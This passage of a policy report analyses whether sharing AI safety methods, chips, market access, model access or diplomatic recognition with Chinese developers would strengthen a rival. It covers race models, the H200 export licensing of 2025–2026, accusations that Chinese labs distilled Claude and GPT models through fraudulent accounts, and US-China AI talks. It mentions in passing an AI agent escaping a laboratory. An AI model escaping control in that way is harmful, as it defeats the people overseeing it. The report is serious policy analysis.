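This is highest when 1 − 2*kp* = 0, so the developer chooses *p* = 1/(2*k*). The risk, *kp*, is therefore always one half. If researchers find a way to halve *k*, the developer doubles its performance and the risk does not change at all. (The figure of one half comes from the simple formula and is not a forecast.)

Now suppose the developer cannot go beyond 8 units of performance, perhaps because it has too few chips:

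| Risk added per unit of performance | Performance the developer would like | Performance it can reach | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 6.25% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 5% | 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 2.5% | 20 | 8 | 20% |

The first improvement, from 10% to 6.25%, does nothing for safety because the developer uses all of it to go faster. Once the developer is going as fast as it can, further improvements do reduce the risk. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the full model and draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. Such companies are already going as fast as they can, while a company that holds back out of caution still has room to speed up.

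The effect is stronger when developers compete, when outsiders suffer much of the harm and when there is no regulation. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement increases the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions: that the improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula decides who wins the race. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research itself raises the limit on performance.

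No one knows how well the model describes real companies. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* says researchers still understand these tradeoffs poorly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan, recommends measuring them in conditions close to real use. It also recommends making safe designs perform better so that developers lose less by choosing them. However, a developer in a race could use that improvement to move faster rather than to become safer.

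Whether sharing safety methods would strengthen Chinese developers depends on what is holding them back. If Chan is right that they have little computing power and are trying to move faster, they are probably already close to the limit of what that computing power allows. They have also published few safety tests, which gives little reason to think they give up much performance for caution. Sharing safety methods with them would then mostly reduce risk. The concern about strengthening a rival seems more serious for the Chinese military, which may be waiting for AI that it can trust. It would also be more serious if a deal included advanced chips, since these would raise the developers' limit.

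Attaching a condition to shared safety methods could also help. In the model, developers can choose any level of risk, and they keep that freedom if an institute shares a method unconditionally. A company has less room to use the method to develop AI faster if the institute asks it to publish a threshold at which it will stop training, and can check that it does. The Chinese industry commitments do not require such thresholds.

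*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without anyone to enforce it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is within a certain range. Critics of inducements would object that the leader is deliberately giving its rival valuable technical knowledge, although the rival gives up something dangerous in exchange.

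### Permissive action links

Supporters of exchange often point to permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

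The United States did not do the same for China or Pakistan. RAND says that conditions favoured sharing with them too, but that American experts had no history of working with Chinese or Pakistani experts, whereas they had worked with Soviet ones. American officials also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. This fear is the "better brakes" objection applied to a real decision, but it doesn't prove the objection right, because we don't know what Pakistan would have done with the devices.

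RAND concludes that contact between experts now could make it easier to cooperate in an emergency later. Experts could meet regularly, get to know their counterparts and discuss how each country manages AI risks, all without revealing secrets.

The comparison with AI is limited because RLHF can make a model more useful as well as safer, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. A state also keeps control of its nuclear weapons and their locks, but users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A method for training such a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore protects the public much less once the weights are released. Tests that a company runs before deciding whether to publish a model are a closer match to the locks.

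The precedent also provides little evidence about inducements. Bucknall and colleagues describe the transfer as a unilateral step the United States took because a safer Soviet arsenal was in its own interest. In this report's terms, it was a concession. The precedent supports sharing safety methods that protect everyone, but it does not show that a rival will make a promise to get them.

### Which way knowledge has flowed

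American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to figures cited by Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often wrote papers with Americans. It still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data. Even so, Americans did most of their AI safety research without foreign co-authors.

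These numbers show that people worked together, but not who learned from whom. They also end before DeepSeek became famous and before the US and Chinese governments began to treat AI as a topic for their leaders' summits.

Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in China, offers better evidence because readers can trace particular people and ideas. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to a Chinese company, while its work on deep residual networks reached developers everywhere because the team, led by Kaiming He, published it.

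This is only one laboratory, and it worked on AI in general rather than on safety, but it suggests that the form of an exchange matters. A published paper helps everyone who can read it, while years of working together also give people skills and contacts that they take to their next employer. Open publication is therefore a better way than a joint laboratory to get safety methods to Chinese developers without shifting the balance of power. US export rules also generally do not restrict published research. But a public paper cannot serve as an inducement, since companies that promise nothing can read it too.

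RAND says that the United States clearly leads China in technical safety research, so Chinese researchers would probably learn more from a technical exchange than American ones would. The Americans might have more to learn about rules and procedures. By January 2025, China had three sets of regulations on AI systems, all of which required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design such a scheme. RAND therefore thinks it safer to start with topics such as incident reporting and risk management, which could still have the "better brakes" effect but would give away fewer technical secrets.

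### Whether Chinese researchers would find it anyway

A common reply to the critics is that China has excellent AI researchers who will eventually discover most of what the Americans know. Keeping a safety method secret would then only delay them and leave their models less safe in the meantime. RAND accepts that there is some truth in this but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress becomes much faster.

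How much sharing a method reduces the lead depends both on how long Chinese researchers would have taken to find it and on how much it speeds up their work. Suppose they would find a method on their own in four months, and that using it speeds up their work by 5%. Sharing it today gives them a gain of 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 months, which is about six days. For one method and a lead of roughly six months, this is a small loss.

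That could change if RAND's condition about faster progress were met. If AI systems did most of the research and a year's worth of progress took a month, the same six days would bring more than two months of progress at the earlier pace. An insight that made research more efficient could also speed up Chinese work by far more than 5%.

Models of technology races give some support to this worry. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when a country will use a risky technology before making it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, the lagging country holds off unless it catches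 up with the leader. A safety exchange that helped it catch up could therefore remove one of its reasons for restraint.

Given these dangers, present evidence supports choosing the subjects of exchange carefully rather than refusing all exchange. A method for checking what a model was trained on, or a test for false answers, would do little to speed up a rival's AI development, even if progress becomes very fast. Unpublished work on more efficient architectures could speed it up more, and a safety institute has no need to share it.

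## Market access, chips and access to models

Chips help a developer train and run every model it makes, and revenue from foreign customers can pay for whatever else it lacks, while a testing protocol helps only with testing. Critics object more to offering chips and market access than to sharing safety methods because Chinese developers would gain more from the chips and revenue.

### Selling abroad

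A company can use foreign sales to improve its models, both by spending the profit on researchers and computing power and by learning from its users. The developer of a coding assistant, for example, can record which tasks the model failed and how users corrected it, then train the next model on those records.

How much a Chinese developer gains from Western customers depends on how they run its model. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, mentions that Airbnb and other large American firms have turned to Chinese open-source models for customer support and programming. The developer usually gets no money or data if a firm downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, but it gets both when customers use the model on the developer's servers. Market access therefore mostly means letting Chinese companies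 sell that hosted service, including to public bodies that now ban it.

Extra revenue also does less for a company that cannot buy chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, puts the unofficial price of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $900,000 in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. If foreign sales left a company with $20 million to spend on chips, it could buy 22 of these servers, or 176 chips, compared with about 530 chips at the earlier price. Market access would therefore strengthen a Chinese developer much more if Washington also relaxed its chip controls. A developer could instead rent chips abroad, although a US rule announced in November 2026 aims to stop that.

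### What Washington allowed Nvidia to sell

Washington has already tried allowing chip sales to China twice. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with much less processing power than its best chips so that it would stay within US export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which halted sales. That summer the administration agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

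The H200 is a far more powerful chip, though two generations behind Nvidia's newest. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began considering applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff gave the US government a share of the proceeds.

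None of these conditions required a Chinese developer to test a model, publish a result or set a limit. The permission was part of a trade policy, so it was a concession rather than an inducement. It doesn't show whether an offer of chips would secure a safety commitment, but it does show who wants the chips and who can block their delivery.

Most of the chips never reached the companies that wanted them:

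| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and its rival AMD asked to export | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | Nearly 880,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing might admit, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that several large internet companies had each received | About 10,000 |

The American figures come from licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026, which Eastland and Ford describe in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, and Alibaba for 75,000 of about 950,000. CNA is the source for the Chinese side.

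In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But Beijing held up the deliveries, and approved the first ones, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

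Nvidia's sales of licensed H200-generation chips in China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November the company told investors that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no public reason.

The reported stockpile in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with these sales. Sales in the previous quarter, the first in which China allowed any, were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or at most about $1.1 billion. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for the combined $3.5 billion, it would have charged less than $6,000 each, far less than the price of an H200. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or the estimate from Reuters' anonymous sources is too high.

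### Dependence or relief

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Engineers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another chip takes time. Each sale also denies a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei some revenue and a customer who would help find faults in its chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, made this case for years. He said in October 2025 that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips from 95% to zero. Kessler likewise said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

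Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies would accept this dependence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. But the Chinese government does not want them to depend on Nvidia, and it controls which chips they can import. It reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favour Chinese chips for inference (running finished models for users).

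The argument that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology would be much weaker if those developers used American chips only for training, where domestic chips are weakest. Chinese chipmakers would still have customers and revenue from the inference market. DeepSeek has already adapted a model to Huawei's chips.

Critics of the sales reply that chips relieve the main shortage. The requests for 3.4 million chips and the tripled server price suggest that Chinese companies could not get enough computing power elsewhere. In the earlier worked example, how much a chip sale would shorten the lead depended strongly on *c*, the share of the benefit that a company could obtain anyway. High prices on the unofficial market suggest that *c* is low for training chips. It is probably higher for inference, because weaker American cards and domestic chips can handle more of that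 work.

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, gives an idea of what the chips can do. The company put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million by pricing about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, on a chip about as fast at calculation as the H200. Ten thousand H200s provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, so they could supply the same amount in about 12 days:

2,800,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 11.7

This leaves out the failed experiments before the final run, and the best models of 2026 need far more computing power. Still, 10,000 chips, the number several companies reportedly received, is enough to matter to a developer, and the 880,000 that BIS approved would matter much more.

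The sales are also relevant to the critics' premise that a developer's capability serves the Chinese state. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when it received its licence. Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were not, because the Pentagon had withdrawn the February 2026 list that added them and did not list them again until June. A company's listing does not prove that the military would have used its chips.

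The critics have the better evidence about the next year or two. The argument about dependence is mainly about the next decade, and nobody has refuted it, but it assumes that Beijing will let its companies become dependent. Beijing held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200 to avoid that.

### What access to a model is worth

Some American models are open-weight, and Chinese companies can already download them. The best ones are closed, so customers send questions to the developer's servers and receive answers. A Chinese company with permission to use such a model could use it to build products or to write code for the company's own research.

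It could also use the model to find flaws in its own software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is especially good at this, and *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear in Beijing of a powerful American model that China cannot use. Access to Mythos would therefore be a valuable offer, but also a dangerous one, because attackers could exploit the flaws it finds.

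The American labs worry most about distillation. A company sends many questions *xᵢ* to the stronger model and collects its answers *yᵢ*. It then adjusts the parameters θ of its own model to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log *p*_θ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here *p*_θ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the company's model assigns to the stronger model's answer. Raising this probability trains the company's model to answer as the stronger one did. The company needs only the text of the answers, so an ordinary account is enough.

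Distillation can transfer real skill with fairly little data. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own R1 model, to teach much smaller models to reason. Labs everywhere distill their own models, but American companies object when competitors distill American models in violation of the terms of service.

### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It described the evidence in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

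| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from almost 25,000 accounts | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |

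In some of these exchanges, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to produce scores for reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Such reasoning is valuable because it shows a weaker model how to reach an answer. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

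OpenAI made a similar charge on 12 February in a memo to a House committee. It said that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions through third-party routers, which disguise a request's origin, and that DeepSeek had also used unauthorised resellers. FDD's summary of the memo describes these methods but doesn't give the number of accounts or exchanges.

The US government then took up the accusations. In April White House official Michael Kratsios warned federal agencies of "industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios reports in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai develop models. They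 also claimed that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

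China's commerce ministry denied the allegations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said that American firms had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but also offered talks. The statement did not address the fraudulent accounts.

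### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic says it identified the developers by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. It says data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against MiniMax's published product plans, and it says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

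Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. OpenAI and the three agencies support the general account, but OpenAI also competes with the Chinese firms, and the agencies may have relied partly on the labs' own data. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using outside data to improve R1. The paper is public, but "outside data" need not mean answers obtained through false accounts.

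It is even harder to establish how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, since DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are far fewer than the 800,000 examples it took from R1. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who concluded that because Chinese developers "distill our models", they "can never get ahead of us". Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat American models at front-end coding, which suggests that Moonshot also adds work of its own.

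CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on private tests than on public ones, a result equally consistent with heavy copying and with tuning the model to well-known questions.

Large-scale distillation probably happened, since the accusations are specific and come from many organisations. The claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development remains unproven. The ministry also complains of double standards, and music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics, which Anthropic defends as fair use. But successful distillation makes a model more capable, whichever side is right about copying.

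### Why the labs refuse access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In autumn 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere whose ownership could put them under Chinese control. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also built limits into its Claude Fable 5 model to keep Chinese labs out, but had to make some concessions after Western researchers objected. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese traffic to its API.

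The New York Times reported in May 2026 that a representative of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic's delegates to give Beijing access to Mythos, at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic refused. Staff at the White House's National Security Council were alarmed when they heard of the request. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of the story, explains that the request was unofficial, but that governments often use such informal meetings to explore what they might later ask for officially.

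As far as was reported, the think tank did not offer a safety commitment in return. Anthropic would probably have refused even if it had. The company was keeping Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and had given it only to the US government and about 40 partner organisations for defensive work.

Even for ordinary models, the labs have reasons not to offer access. They struggle to tell customers from copiers. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. If Anthropic sold access to Moonshot, Moonshot might use a legitimate account to copy Claude, which Anthropic now tries to stop it from doing through false ones. Anthropic would also have trouble explaining the sale to Congress, which it has asked to penalise Chinese labs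 for distillation.

The case for supervised access is that a lab knows who holds an official account, can read what the holder sends and can limit the number of requests. If Anthropic allowed a Chinese developer 10,000 exchanges a month for safety tests, the developer would need more than 28 years to reach the 3.4 million that Moonshot allegedly obtained. But a company that can get millions of exchanges illicitly is unlikely to make a burdensome promise in return for 10,000 legitimate ones a month. Supervised access would be more attractive if the labs first got better at blocking false accounts.

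For Mythos, a lab could share the model's findings instead of the model. It could, for instance, search widely used Chinese software for flaws and report them to the maker for repair. The Chinese side would get some of the protection it wants and no chance to distil the model. (This is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it publicly as part of a deal.)

### What the giver can take back

A benefit that the giver can withdraw gives a developer a reason to keep its promise and limits the damage if the developer doesn't. The table ranks the offers from easiest to hardest to reverse.

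| Offer | What the giver can stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a closed model | All further use, within hours | Answers it has saved, and any ability it has distilled from them |
| Rented computing power abroad | All further use, within hours | Models it has already trained |
| Permission to sell in a market | Future sales, once a new rule takes effect | Past revenue and user data |
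| Advanced chips | Future deliveries and some support | Chips that work for years |
| Model weights or copied abilities | Nothing | Everything |

A lab can quickly withdraw subscribers' access to a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US government ordered it to limit Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens, partly because officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic then removed both models from the market for everyone.

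A Chinese developer that lost its official subscription might go back to unofficial accounts. When Anthropic bans a false account, the reseller opens another, and a single network ran more than 20,000 at once. The developer would also keep whatever it had already distilled, so even the most reversible offer can leave it with a permanent gain unless the Western lab limits use from the start.

Governments could make chip sales more reversible by delivering in instalments. Suppose a company values each quarter's delivery at 1 unit, expects *n* more deliveries and could gain *G* units by secretly breaking its promise. If the giver needs *d* quarters to notice, the company still receives *d* deliveries and loses the rest. It therefore has a reason to keep the promise only if:

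*n* − *d* > *G*

With eight quarterly deliveries to come, a company that could gain 3 units by cheating would lose 6 if Washington took two quarters to notice. It would therefore do better to keep its word. If Washington took six quarters to notice, the company would lose only 2 units and would do better to cheat. At 10,000 chips a quarter, it would also keep the 60,000 chips it received while cheating. If Washington had delivered all the chips at the start, the company would have no future deliveries to lose.

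The dependence argument applies here, because a company that needs Nvidia's next delivery has more to lose if supplies are cut off. But each time Washington threatens a cut-off, it gives Beijing another reason to develop its own chips, and as those chips improve, Nvidia's deliveries become less valuable. Renting out chips in a third country avoids part of this problem, since the owner can end the contract and keep the hardware. The November 2026 rule takes the opposite approach.

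A benefit must also be fairly unlikely to be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the developer's safety commitment. In June 2026 Anthropic's paying customers lost access to two models because of a dispute between the company and the White House. In November Nvidia stopped deliveries that Washington had approved, and did not say why. A Chinese developer has little reason to keep a safety commitment in return for chips or access to models if it expects to lose them whatever it does.

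## Recognition and official talks

Recognition transfers no chips, models or research methods, so it could strengthen a rival only indirectly. A company with a good reputation abroad may win over cautious customers or become harder for Washington to sanction. Recognition may also give a government more influence over international rules, or only prestige.

### Companies, governments and attendance

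The company Zhipu, now Z.ai, gained recognition in Seoul. The Chinese government also gained some in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Some of a company's recognition can pass to the state, because Beijing can cite a well-regarded developer as proof that China handles AI responsibly.

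Praise can work as an inducement when a company has to do something specific to earn it. For example, a testing institute could commend Z.ai for publishing the results of a particular safety test, and say nothing about its next model until Z.ai publishes the results for that model too. In Seoul, by contrast, the company, then known as Zhipu, received recognition just for attending and signing the safety commitments.

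Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University credits the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai with emphasising safety evaluation in their recent public remarks (Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). This praise is for what they said, and gives little indication of how much testing their companies do.

In talks between governments, it is hard to avoid giving China recognition just for attending, because American officials cannot discuss AI accidents with Chinese officials without treating China as a country worth talking to.

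### The official talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz reports in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. More than two years passed before officials held talks on AI again.

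In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. On AI, each side promised the other only to meet. The rest of the deal consisted of Chinese commitments on American soybeans, energy and aircraft, and Trump's invitation to Xi to visit the White House, according to Asia Times (2026). Both governments spoke of "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu (2026) writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington came away "advertising deals" and Beijing "advertising a doctrine". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the countries as "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

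On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists loosening those controls among Xi's main requests for the state visit to Washington that followed.

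At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an incident-reporting channel that Washington had proposed. Beijing got a state visit and a regular place in talks about AI risk, but no sign of looser chip controls. Neither government announced any limit on its own developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

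**Shenzhen, November 2026.** On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This part of the talks is closest to a developer's safety commitment because it concerns what a company does before it releases a model. An exchange limited to written procedures would fall at the low-risk end of Bucknall and colleagues' ratings.

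Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account was vaguer, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Both sides stated a principle, but neither said how compliance would be checked. Xi gave Trump an airport welcome that broke nearly five decades of precedent. Xi got no relief on chips, because the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions three days before the meeting.

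The governments describe the same agreements differently in places. The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the November wording from Rediff (2026), which quotes Bessent and the Chinese state news agency. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
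| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Military AI | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | The countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government then published a text that used "AI". This difference is small but telling. The difference over military AI matters more, because a general wish for human control does not rule out any particular weapon.

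On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

By early December it was unclear whether the new arrangements were working. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, so the round promised for November may not have happened. The governments had also not publicly defined an incident. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged them to agree on a definition and decide which incidents each must report. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

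### Information for Washington, time for Beijing

Some former US officials argue that Washington should want these talks even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what its "successes and failures" are. She said it also helps them understand, and possibly exploit, China's vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

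If Chu is right, the critics overlook a benefit of official talks. American experts can already study Chinese research papers and open-weight models, but talks could reveal things that nobody publishes, such as which failures worry Chinese officials or which agency would respond if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

Xiao points out, however, that in both countries companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks, while governments have the authority, so a delegation of officials may not know the most useful answers. Beijing also has little reason to send its best engineers to a meeting that, according to Chu, is partly meant to find Chinese weaknesses. McGuire says Beijing sent diplomats to Geneva. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Washington has learned, since governments rarely publish what they find out in such meetings.

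Critics say official talks give Beijing standing and time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), which covers the May summit as a whole, concludes that Xi seemed to be "buying more time and strategic space for China" and hoping to forestall new tariffs and export controls. Chinese developers would presumably use any extra time to advance. In December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected calls to slow down, saying "Development is paramount".

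But talks give Beijing more time only if Washington would have acted sooner without them. If a friendly summit delays a new chip rule by two months, for example, the harm to the American lead comes from the computing power Chinese companies buy or rent in those months that the rule would have blocked.

### Protection from sanctions

The record of 2026 suggests that talks give China little protection:

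- In the summer, after the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies.
- On 3 September Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Five days later, three US agencies issued their advisory on distillation, which was an accusation and not a sanction but came less than two weeks before the New York talks.
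- On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, three days before the Shenzhen summit.

Some evidence, however, fits the critics' view that diplomacy delays action. The Pentagon did not put Alibaba, Baidu and BYD back on its list of companies with alleged military ties until June, after the Beijing summit, though the timing does not establish its reason. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Beijing is relying on its relationship with Trump to stop a "spiral" of export controls. Nobody outside the administration knows which restrictions it considered and dropped.

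Recognition did not protect Zhipu either. The US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025, about eight months after it signed the Seoul commitments. This is the clearest test so far of whether signing helps a company, though one case cannot show that it never does.

### Sales to cautious buyers

Nobody seems to have measured whether a safety commitment helps a Chinese developer sell its models. Airbnb started using Chinese models without waiting for their developers to earn recognition in the West. Buyers who hesitate often worry that their data will reach Beijing or that the models contain hidden backdoors, and a promise to test for catastrophic risks would not address either concern.

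Official statements can drive away a company's customers. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor vulnerability in the model. Official praise could plausibly attract customers, though the effect is probably weaker, because a buyer has more to lose from a backdoor than to gain from a supplier's good reputation.

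Even on a fairly generous guess about added revenue, recognition would have little effect on a developer's capability. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year abroad and recognition raises this by 5%. If it spent the extra $5 million on H200 servers at the unofficial price of about $900,000 each, it could buy five servers, or 40 chips, compared with the roughly 10,000 chips that several large Chinese companies have each reportedly received. The guess would be too low if recognition opened a large market that had been closed to the company, such as government contracts, but most of the gain would then come from market access.

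### Influence over rules and prestige

China has already gained influence over international AI rules without much help from the West. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke at the opening ceremony of the conference in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

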